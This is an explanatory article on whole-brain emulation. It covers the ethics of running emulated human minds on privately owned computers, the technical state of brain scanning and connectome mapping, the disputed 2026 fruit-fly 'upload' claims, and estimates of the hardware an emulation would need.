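# Whole-brain emulation and the ethics of running simulated human minds on private hardware

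## What a brain emulation is, and why it matters whose computer it runs on

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing the workings of a particular brain in a computer, in enough detail that the model thinks and acts as the brain's owner would. Older writing often calls it mind uploading. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the closest models are of small animals such as worms and flies. Most of the research concerns neuroscience and computing rather than ethics.

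Suppose a woman arranges for a company to preserve and scan her brain when she dies. Mapping a brain finely enough means slicing it up, so she is dead by the time the data exist, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field. The company stores the data and promises to start her up one day in pleasant surroundings. Some years later an employee copies the file, and nobody notices because the original is still there. The copy passes through a few hands to a man who never met her, and he runs it on a computer in his spare room. If the technology works as its advocates hope, something in that computer now remembers her childhood, knows her husband's name and wants to know where it is. It sees and hears whatever the man feeds in, and nothing visible from the street shows that it is there.

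A *scan file* is the stored data from which a computer can start an emulation of a particular brain; the company has one and the man has a copy. An *instance* is one running copy of the emulation, and a single scan file can yield as many instances as there are machines to run them. The *host* is whoever controls the machine on which an instance runs, in this case the man. His computer is *private hardware*, meaning that he owns and operates it and outsiders cannot by default see what it computes. The *emulated person*, whom some writers call an "em", is the person, if there is one, who exists while the instance runs. The writer Holden Karnofsky's term "digital person" is broader. According to EA Forum's *Digital person*, it covers digital "descendants" of humans as well as emulations of them.

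*Subjective time* is time as the emulated person would experience it, calculated as running time multiplied by running speed. If the man's computer runs the model at a hundred times the speed of a living brain, a 48-hour weekend comes to 200 days of modelled brain activity. Whether that would feel like 200 days, or like anything, depends on whether the model is conscious.

A *moral patient* is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. A being can be a moral patient without having a sense of right and wrong. EA Forum's *Moral patienthood* gives the example of a baby, who cannot act on moral reasons but is still owed care. Nearly everyone agrees that ordinary humans are moral patients, but people disagree about embryos, non-human animals, and conscious software, if any ever exists.

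### Emulation and simulation

The man might have a program in his spare room that talks like the dead woman but is much simpler than an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish the two using definitions from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote the field's founding technical study in 2008. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the processes that produced them. An *emulation* matches the outputs by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

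Much of the definition depends on the phrase "at a chosen level". One modeller may treat each neuron as a simple unit that either fires or doesn't. Another may track the ion channels in the cell's membrane, or even individual molecules. Each model can count as an emulation at its own level, and nobody yet knows which level a human mind would need. Zanichelli and colleagues regard that as a question for experiment.

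Their example is a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would contain any physical trace of the memory and could draw on it, or else report that it had no such memory.

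The example slightly overstates how reliable an emulation's memories would be. People also invent childhood memories and believe them, and a faithful emulation would do the same. A confident false answer therefore would not prove that the man is running a chatbot. A true answer would be evidence of emulation only to a listener who knew what had happened in the woman's childhood and knew that no diary or letter had recorded it. Examining how the model is built and where its data came from would be a surer test, but an outsider cannot do that on a private machine.

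How much must a model contain before it counts? Zanichelli and colleagues propose a floor, which they call a *minimal brain emulation*. In the web version of their work, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the floor has five parts:

- The model covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate connectome constrains it. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and of the synapses, the junctions through which they signal to one another.
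- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least "point neurons", which add up incoming signals and fire past a threshold but have no shape or internal parts.
- It operates on the timescale at which real neurons fire.

The connectome requirement excludes many brain simulations, however large they are. Teams have run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but no one has a human connectome, so those networks cannot reproduce the wiring of any actual person, as emulating the woman in the example would require.

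An emulation can count as "whole brain" without including every neuron. The full report sets the threshold at 90 percent of the brain's neurons, while the web version requires 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of brain volume. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a model could omit up to 8.6 billion under the first definition and 4.3 billion under the second. The volume condition matters because a neuron count alone would allow all the missing neurons to be in the same place.

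Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on plasticity, the capacity of connections to change with experience, and on neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that alters how whole circuits behave. The web version's five-part list of minimum requirements includes neither. Under that wording, a model could qualify as an emulation of the woman's brain even if it could not form a lasting memory of anything that happened to it after it started.

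Zanichelli and colleagues state explicitly that a model can meet these minimum criteria and still be unfaithful, because how closely its predictions match the biological brain is a separate measurement. The criteria also leave out consciousness, the preservation of personality and the ethics of emulation. A model could therefore meet every criterion and behave nothing like the woman, and whether it felt anything would remain open. If a cut-down model failed the criteria, that would not show that it feels nothing, and nobody designed the criteria for deciding whom the law should protect.

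### Where the idea came from

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave one of the best-known early descriptions of brain emulation. A robot surgeon works through a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, replacing each layer with a program that does the same job. The patient is willing, and Moravec saw the procedure as a way to escape death.

In his 1994 essay "If uploads come first", the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen once such minds could be copied. According to the summary in LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation*, he argued that an uploaded mind might keep copying itself to take on more work until a copy's labour earned no more than the copy cost to run. The world would become vastly richer, and many people would lose their jobs. Copying has been central to the economics of emulation ever since, and it is also why the company in the example still has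 its own copy after the theft.

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom turned the speculation into an engineering question by asking what a scanner would have to resolve and what a computer would have to calculate. According to the same LessWrong summary, they concluded that a human emulation would be possible before the middle of the century if technological trends held and there was enough funding, which are both large conditions. Sandberg returned to feasibility in a 2013 chapter and took up the ethics in a 2014 paper, both listed in the further reading for EA Forum's *Whole brain emulation*. The field has stayed small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

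Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) then described a society of emulated workers, or "ems". As a critique on the economics site Econlib (2016) points out, much of the book argues by analogy that ems will tend to act as humans do in the same situation because they are copies of humans. That inference requires copies far more faithful than the minimal criteria guarantee. The critique also objects to Hanson's warning that robots would dominate the world. It argues that biological humans would live very well in his scenario, and that ems would dominate them only in the sense that rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders. That is a fair reply about the biological humans, but it is less reassuring for an emulated worker who exists as a file on someone else's machine.

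### The private machine

Hanson's hosts want work done, so they have some reason to keep their emulated workers functioning, but the man in the spare room may have no such reason. On 29 June 2011, a user named NancyLebovitz asked on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, "Is it possible to prevent the torture of ems?" She observed that people on the forum tended to assume the main danger to emulated people would be a badly programmed AI. She thought deliberate cruelty by biological humans and other ems was also extremely likely. She found it hard to imagine a world where uploading was easy but security was good enough to stop anyone from torturing a copy.

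In the replies, one commenter expected ordinary crime-fighting, with a persistent underworld and steady work for the police. Another thought that if people learned which programs were conscious, abuse need be no worse than it is now. The counterargument was that plenty of people with a taste for cruelty hold back because they fear the consequences, and a desktop computer would let them indulge it at home, with almost no risk of getting caught, on a victim they could easily tell themselves was not human. This seems the better argument, because it assumes only that fear of discovery restrains some people, not that people will become crueller. Others suggested remedies, including surprise inspections of computers.

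*Digital minds must be protected from torture*, a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, raises the same worry, starting from economic growth. If AI automates human labour, the stock of computing hardware should grow enormously. The post expects that private citizens will still own many computers and be free to run more or less what they like on them, as they are now. Some of the software available by then may be conscious, including uploads of humans or animals, and some owners will abuse it unless something stops them.

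Of these steps, the one about ownership is the most secure, since it describes the present, and the one about consciousness is the most contested. On cruelty, the post cites people who say online that they enjoy putting characters generated by language models through gory or distressing scenes. This is evidence that they enjoy the fiction, and many of them might recoil from a victim they believed to be real, but the argument requires only a few who would not. The post does not estimate how many minds private computers could hold, and its author asks for someone to work it out.

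An obvious objection is that anyone who wants to can already torture an animal in secret, and this has not transformed the world. The post replies that someone could design digital minds to suffer far more intensely than any biological creature can, and probably for longer, though its author is unsure how a computer's speed relates to that of a mind running on it. The point about intensity is weaker for the woman in the example, because an emulation of her brain would begin with her capacity for pain, and going beyond it would mean altering the model. Copying is the more immediate difference, because the man could create each new victim from the same file, while someone who torments animals needs another animal each time.

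She is also worse off than a prisoner in a locked cellar. A neighbour may hear the prisoner shout, relatives can report her missing, and if she gets out, she can show a doctor her injuries. The emulated woman's shout is program output that reaches nobody unless the host connects it to something. Her family buried her years ago and the company still has its file, so nobody has reason to report her missing, and the man can delete the instance when he has finished. Any protection would have to come from outside, and the post concedes that full prevention seems to need intensive monitoring of what people compute, which would seriously harm privacy and risk concentrating power in whoever does the monitoring.

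Whether anyone should consider accepting those burdens depends on three questions. Can anyone build a working emulation of a human brain and run it on a machine that a private person could own? Would the emulation be conscious, or just a very detailed model of a conscious being? And could someone outside the house find out? If such an emulation can't be built, the case remains hypothetical. If it can be built but feels nothing, the man has stolen some extremely private data, which is bad enough, but he isn't hurting anyone. If she is conscious and no outsider can tell, a law against hurting her will protect her only if he chooses to obey it.

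## How a brain would be turned into a running model, and how far the work has come

To emulate the woman in the example, a team would have to preserve her brain, image it finely enough to show every synapse, trace the wiring, work out how each neuron behaves, run the result with some kind of body attached, and check that it worked. Laboratories can now do the imaging and tracing for a whole fruit fly. Nobody has completed the later steps in full for any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons.

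### Preserving and imaging the brain

Preservation turns a fresh brain into a block of stiffened tissue. Chemicals called fixatives bind the tissue's proteins together so that its structure stays in place. They also stop all activity, so the block holds the wiring but no record of how the neurons were firing. Whatever decays or washes out before imaging can't be recovered in later steps.

Telling neighbouring synapses apart takes a resolution of roughly 10 to 20 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Nearly all existing synapse-level maps were made with electron microscopes. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with a beam of electrons. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, the images show where the synapses are but very little of their chemistry, such as which neurotransmitter a neuron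 releases or which receptors are on the receiving side. Those details help determine how strongly one neuron affects another. The method is also slow for anything the size of a mammal's brain.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue by soaking it in a gel that swells, which moves the contents far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. Maximilian Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, describes twentyfold enlargement in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. Coloured labels can mark particular proteins in the swollen tissue, so the images show some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss. In mouse cortex the technique has reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres, which is fine enough to trace neurons. Other teams have imaged entire mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, but at a coarser resolution.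 No team has yet imaged a whole mammalian brain at both that speed and 20-nanometre resolution.

Both methods destroy the brain, and no non-invasive scan can replace them. Functional MRI and EEG, the usual ways of monitoring a living human brain, cannot pick out single neurons, let alone synapses. Light scatters within about a millimetre of tissue, and electrons penetrate much less. X-ray microscopes can image thicker pieces and have resolved synapses, but only in prepared samples under specialised laboratory conditions.

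One advantage of working on dead tissue is that a team can spend years on a fixed brain, whereas a recording from a living animal has to finish before the animal tires or dies. But the work uses up the brain, so if the team later finds that it should have labelled another protein, it can't go back and do so.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images at a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction would take up about 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse brain and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a human brain, enough to fill 2 to 2.8 billion one-terabyte drives. The best recent compression methods shrink such data by up to 128 times, which would reduce the human images to 16 to 22 exabytes. The map that software extracts from the images would be far smaller, on the order of petabytes (thousands of terabytes). The woman's scan file would contain that map and whatever chemical detail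 the model needs, so the employee in the example could copy the file without copying the images.

### Tracing the wiring

Tracing turns the images into a list of neurons and connections. Software lines up neighbouring images and follows each neuron's outline from image to image. The result can go into a table, or matrix, in which A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. Modellers can also give each entry a sign, positive if the connection excites the receiving neuron and negative if it inhibits it (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

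The software can lose a thin branch and break one neuron into pieces, or follow the branch into a neighbour and join two neurons that never touched. People then have to find and correct these errors. According to Mineault, proofreading for the first version of FlyWire, the complete map of a female fly's brain, took 33 person-years. The finished map has 139,255 neurons. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need about 20 million person-years. This is an underestimate, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated in shape.

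The cost of mapping each neuron in a brain has fallen sharply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original map of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. It took 15 years, and researchers traced neurons by hand on printed photographs. Recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, so the cost per neuron would have to fall by at least the same factor again for a human map to be practical.

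Better software may provide part of it. The latest tracing programs have cut important kinds of error by a factor of ten or more, and proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain now costs about as much as imaging it. Another approach gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, a barcode that shows up as a colour, so that a computer can match a severed branch to the right cell. If living neurons have to make these proteins, though, the method will suit laboratory mice much better than people who arrange to have their brains preserved at death.

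### From a wiring diagram to working neurons

Even a perfect map of the brain's wiring would not be enough to work out what the neurons do. It would show how many synapses connect two cells but, as Mineault points out, not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the cells on either side. Modellers take some of these values from published experiments, guess others, and adjust the rest until the model's activity looks right.

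Scientists have known the worm's wiring longer than any other animal's, but it still does not predict the worm's activity. In one experiment, researchers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often travelled differently from what the anatomy predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

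Recording the living brain would supply many of the missing values. No team has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, and recordings from people cover only tiny volumes of the brain, in patients who need electrodes for medical reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and applying what they learn to larger brains. A model of the woman would rely almost entirely on rules learned from other brains, mostly those of animals.

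The model then needs a body, real or virtual, because each movement changes the input a brain receives next. A body also lets researchers test the model. They can compare its activity with recordings they did not use to fit it, or compare its behaviour with the animal's. They can also disturb the model and the animal in the same way, for instance by silencing one neuron, and see whether they respond alike. The field has no agreed standard for passing these tests. A human emulation would be harder to test because the scan would have killed the only person it could be checked against. Testers would have to rely on earlier recordings and the memories of people who knew her.

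### Five nervous systems

The table shows how far the work has come for the five animals that Zanichelli and colleagues cover. The mouse model's size comes from the Allen Institute, the Seattle research organisation where one of these researchers works.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Largest or most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete maps | about half | 136 detailed neurons driving a virtual body |
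| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged several times, tracing under way | about 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch single spikes | models of particular circuits |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete maps from a male and a female | tens of thousands | whole brain, simplified neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
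| Human | about 86 billion | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, mostly unproofread | small samples in patients | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

The worm C. elegans should be easy to emulate, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. The most complete model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 neurons using 14 types of ion channel, and these neurons control a body with 96 muscles. The only behaviour it reproduces is crawling towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. Five of the neurons were checked against electrical recordings, and the properties of the others were inferred from the groups they belong to.

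Another team ignored the biophysics and trained artificial neural networks to predict a worm's brain activity from recordings of 284 animals. The predictions held for up to about 20 seconds. By the team's scaling estimate, extending that to about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. A further difficulty is that 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age. Nobody knows how much those differences matter to a worm, but in a person some of them would presumably store memories.

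Zebrafish larvae are the best vertebrate candidates because they are transparent, so researchers can observe activity in most of the brain through a microscope. A complete wiring map would let them relate the brain's structure to its activity in an animal whose neurons signal much as ours do.

The largest piece of human brain mapped at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre. It contains some 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully proofread 104 of the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues give its share of the brain as 0.00007 percent in one place and 0.000001 percent in another. The first figure is close, since one cubic millimetre is about 0.00008 percent of a brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, but the second is far too low.

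In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, at 1/120th of natural speed for about five minutes of biological time. The run tested computing capacity and did not model a particular person's brain. Schons explains in Asimov Press that the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, though MRI can't show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

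### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

The fruit fly is the largest animal with both a complete wiring map and a working model built from it. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) represents every neuron in the map as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge, and fires if the total passes a threshold. All the units have identical settings. The strength of each connection is its synapse count, made negative if the connection is inhibitory, multiplied by one constant for the entire brain. The team found this constant by trial and error.

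This is about as crude as a whole-brain model can be, but it worked surprisingly well. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. They also used the model to identify pathways involved in grooming, and its activity patterns were reasonably close to recordings from real flies. Wiring alone evidently carries a good deal of information about function, at least in an insect whose brain varies little between individuals.

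In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself, and eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that this was the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a body. Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, but the post does not explain what the percentage measures. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives 95 percent, but for the earlier model, which had no body, so neither number should count as a score for the fly in the video.

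Two days later the company published a much more careful description, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, switches on the matching sensory neurons.
2. Activity spreads through Shiu's brain model.
3. The program reads a few "descending" neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain towards the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
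4. The virtual body carries out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses.

The trouble is in the last two steps. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, but Eon used only a few and set by hand how strongly each one affected the body. The body was an existing model, NeuroMechFly, with controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The company also says the visual activity shown in the video is "somewhat decorative" and has little influence on what the simulated fly does.

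*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the episode, notes that Eon's model had no neurons from the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons there turn a command to walk into coordinated movements of six legs. The essay argues that a short script telling the body to groom when dusty, eat when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video.

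Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues made the point with an experiment in *The digital sphinx*, a preprint posted about two weeks after Eon's announcement. They connected a model of the nervous system of the worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly body. They then used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score, to train an artificial neural network to translate between the two, and the fly walked.

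The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes other neuroscientists with similar worries. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network connected in this way might make the body walk, and that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model did better. The Transmitter also reports that Eon trained its system with deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. In both accounts, the ability to walk comes from outside the fly's wiring.

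According to the sphinx paper, a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but reviewers for the journal eLife noted that this had not been tested. Another reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the training may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. The experiment therefore shows that walking is poor evidence of a faithful brain model. It does not show that Shiu's model is worthless, since the earlier result about sugar and feeding involved no virtual body. The missing test is to scramble the fly's connections, run the same demonstration, and see which behaviours survive.

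Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advised Eon privately, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted his comment. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reports that the neuroscientists Shahab Bakhtiari in Montreal and Alexander Bates at Harvard found the company's write-up too thin to support so large a claim. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for the field to agree on definitions and measures of success. Shiu conceded much of the argument, telling The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might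 prefer the term "digital twin" or "embodied model".

Newer maps may fill the gap between brain and body. On 8 June 2026, *Nature* published a wiring map of the fly's whole nervous system and its links with the rest of the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Janelia's recently released map of a male fly also includes the nerve cord, so a modeller can in principle connect the brain to the muscles through the fly's own wiring.

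People responded to Janelia's map with many videos in which fly brains appeared to play computer games. Mineault examined how these worked in September 2026 and found that most of those with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly playing the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. He concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly, and that getting an intact connectome to sense and act by itself was still a research problem.

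### Synapses that change

Andregg noted in the announcement that the neurons in Eon's fly follow no rules for plasticity, so the fly cannot form long-term memories. This limitation matters more for human emulation than any involving the fly's legs.

Synapses in a living brain change constantly. A busy synapse can become stronger or weaker for a few seconds. Longer-lasting changes develop over minutes and hours, and neuroscientists widely regard these as part of how memory works. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. A model with frozen synapses has only what the scan captured. Activity circulating in the network might hold a thought for seconds or perhaps minutes, but the model would form no lasting memories. An emulation of the woman built this way might remember her wedding but have to ask every few minutes where she was.

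To add plasticity, researchers need to know the rule by which each type of synapse changes, given its present state and the signals that reach it. They can't read these rules directly from a scan. Microscopes that resolve synapses well enough require dead tissue, so they show each synapse at only one moment, and learning the rule requires observing the same synapse before and after it changes. Researchers can measure neurons grown in a dish repeatedly, but only under artificial conditions. They have formulas that fit how synapses respond to standard laboratory stimulation, but don't know whether these formulas hold for the irregular activity of a brain during ordinary behavior.

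The chemistry involved is also easy to disturb. Sleep, stress and hormones affect what people remember, and benzodiazepines, a common family of sedatives, can stop someone forming new memories while leaving them able to hold a conversation. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore be convincing at first, then drift away from the original in its moods and habits of learning. An hour-long test would not detect this drift. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even in animals, recordings are at least a hundred times shorter than a lifetime.

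Schons argues that any viable emulation must include plasticity, along with the wiring, realistic neural activity, some cells other than neurons, and influences such as hormones. No existing model has all of these. It is hard to see how an emulation without plasticity could count as a person surviving. It might still matter a great deal ethically if it could feel anything during the minutes it ran.

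### What a human scan would cost, and when

The mouse brain is the usual intermediate step toward a human one, and estimates of the cost and time needed to map it have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Schons, who cites those figures, now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough.

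That is a reduction of at least seventyfold, from more than $100 per neuron to about $1.40. Schons bases the lower figure on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes, and PATHFINDER, a Google tracing program that can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so proofreading one at that rate would take around 7.4 million hours, and the work would have to run in parallel on a very large scale. Nobody has yet combined the three methods on a whole mouse brain, so Schons's price looks like a future target that they might make possible. The McGovern Institute at MIT is more cautious and estimates that mapping the mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years. The fly map took hundreds of scientists six years.

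A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so scaling up Wellcome's plan would take 240,000 electron microscopes running for a year. In one of the best fine-resolution runs so far, expansion microscopy covered a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that pace, imaging a human brain in a year would take some 900,000 microscopes. Optics about 56 times faster already exist, but their resolution is too coarse for tracing. If engineers could bring that speed to fine imaging, the number would drop to about 16,000. The microscopes and their operators would fill something like a large factory, and imaging alone would cost billions of dollars.

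Estimates of when brain emulation might happen vary, partly because they rest on different standards for what counts. Schons expects a human brain to run on a computer "in the next few decades", and the Allen Institute says much the same, with full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish in three to eight years. Yet *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* says that much of the fly research community thought an uploaded fly was probably decades away. A model can meet the minimum criteria of Zanichelli and colleagues and still be unfaithful to the animal, while the essay's standard is a virtual fly that could do everything the original could, indefinitely. The longer estimate is the relevant one for anyone who hopes to survive as an emulation.

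Advanced AI could speed up the work by taking over the tracing, the analysis and the design of experiments, but it could not do much about how long the chemistry and cell growth take. Fixing, staining and swelling tissue takes weeks, and neurons in a dish need months to mature. A careful team would also want a working mouse emulation before it destroyed a human brain. A human emulation would therefore probably come at least a year after AI capable of running the research, or about six months after if nearly everything worked the first time.

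Rules for how human neurons behave and change should largely carry over from one person to the next, so the field would pay for most of the research into them only once. Each new person would still need their own scan, but copying a finished scan file would not require the microscopes used to make it.

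## What hardware one emulated person needs

A scan file of a few petabytes would fit on a hundred or so of the largest hard drives, so a thief could take the woman's scan away in a van. Running it is much harder, because the processors may need any synapse's details within a fraction of a millisecond. Those details therefore have to be kept in fast memory nearby. That memory is expensive, and a brain model needs an enormous amount of it.

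Most figures below are in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that AI companies have bought in very large numbers. A GPU does thousands of calculations in parallel, and the H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory.

### One step of simulated time

A computer runs a brain model in small steps, usually of a millisecond or a tenth of a millisecond. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, describe the procedure for Fudan University's run of 86 billion simplified neurons. The voltage V of each neuron follows the equation

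C × dV/dt = −g(V − E) + I

where C is the neuron's capacity to store charge, g is how fast charge leaks away, E is the resting voltage and I is the current coming in. Each step then goes like this:

1. Every chip updates the voltages of the neurons it holds.
2. Neurons whose voltage has passed the threshold fire. The chip resets them and lists them.
3. The chips send these lists to one another, because a neuron's targets may be on any chip.
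4. Each chip looks up the synapses where spikes have arrived, adds their strengths and updates the currents, which feed into the next step.

The arithmetic is simple, but for each spike a chip has to fetch a few bytes about a synapse, do one or two operations on them, and then fetch a few more from another part of memory. GPUs work fast on long runs of neighbouring data, and scattered reads leave them mostly idle. Each Fudan chip could in theory do about 9 trillion operations a second. The fastest part of the step ran at 0.15 trillion, less than 2 percent of that maximum, and adding up the incoming spikes ran at less than 0.1 percent of it.

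Communication is the other bottleneck, since no chip can finish a step until the spikes from all the others have arrived. Lu and colleagues tested how much the brain's layout contributes to this delay. They built an artificial network in which each 3-millimetre cube of tissue connected to only two neighbours, and compared it with a brain-like network with the same number of neurons, synapses and chips. The artificial network ran much faster. Real brains have long-range connections throughout, and a computer has to send the spikes for all of them over its cables.

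### Estimates by level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the hardware requirements by multiplying the number of parts in a brain by the operations each part needs per time step and the number of time steps per second. The result depended almost entirely on which parts they counted.

| Level of detail | Operations a second | Memory (terabytes) | When $1 million would buy the processing |
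|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 to 2068 |
| Metabolism | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044 to 2087 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 310 trillion | 2111 to 2201 |

According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in the workshop behind the roadmap considered the first three levels the most plausible, which still leaves a ten-million-fold range. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves said the numbers were rough. The inputs they list for spiking neurons (10¹⁵ connections, ten operations each, a thousand times a second) actually multiply to 10¹⁹ operations per second.

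The earlier dates were based on supercomputers continuing to get cheaper at the pace of the time, and the first date was badly wrong. El Capitan, a supercomputer completed in 2024, reaches about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million. Processing has also improved much faster than memory since the roadmap, which predicted that processing would be the more serious problem. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

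In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain in two scenarios. The simpler one uses point neurons, each of which requires 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. For 86 billion neurons, that is roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, excluding synapses. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five connected compartments with their own ion channels, and includes synapses that weaken with use and recover. It requires about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Synapses account for 98 percent of this, because there are about 170 trillion of them and the program updates each one 10,000 times a second.

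The requirements could exceed either scenario's figures. Both scenarios leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulation and the brain's non-neuronal cells, and some researchers think a faithful model of a neuron might need hundreds of compartments. The figures also exclude the computing needed to fit the model to data beforehand, and nobody has a good estimate of how much that would be.

Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that a human emulation would need a cluster on the scale of Colossus, which the AI company xAI built with 100,000 H100s. An H100's general-purpose circuits can do about 67 trillion operations a second at ordinary 32-bit precision, so 100,000 H100s can do 6.7 × 10¹⁸, about half of what the five-compartment model needs. Colossus has a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about seven times what the model needs, but that figure is for circuits designed to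 multiply the large, dense grids of numbers used in AI. Those circuits are of little use for simulating sparse spikes.

### From operations to chips

Dividing 1.4 × 10¹⁹ by 67 trillion gives about 209,000 H100s, and memory bandwidth is a tighter constraint than arithmetic. If each synapse takes 16 bytes, the whole model takes up 2.7 petabytes, which 34,000 chips could hold. But a program that updates every synapse at every step has to read all 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so it would take about 9 million chips.

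Most of that reading is unnecessary, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. At nearly every step, no spike reaches a given synapse, and its state decays along a known curve. An *event-driven* program updates the synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating all the decay since the last update at once. A quantity x with time constant τ decays to x × e^(−t/τ) after time t. Handling one spike this way takes about 100 operations, whereas stepping through a full second takes 80,000.

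At one spike a second, the method reduces computation for synapses 800-fold, but for the whole model only about 44-fold, because the five-compartment neurons change continuously and still need an update at every step. The reduction would be smaller in practice. Zanichelli and colleagues note that tracking a vast number of simultaneous events adds overhead, and that most GPU software for brain models does not support the method yet. A 10-fold to 50-fold reduction seems a fair guess.

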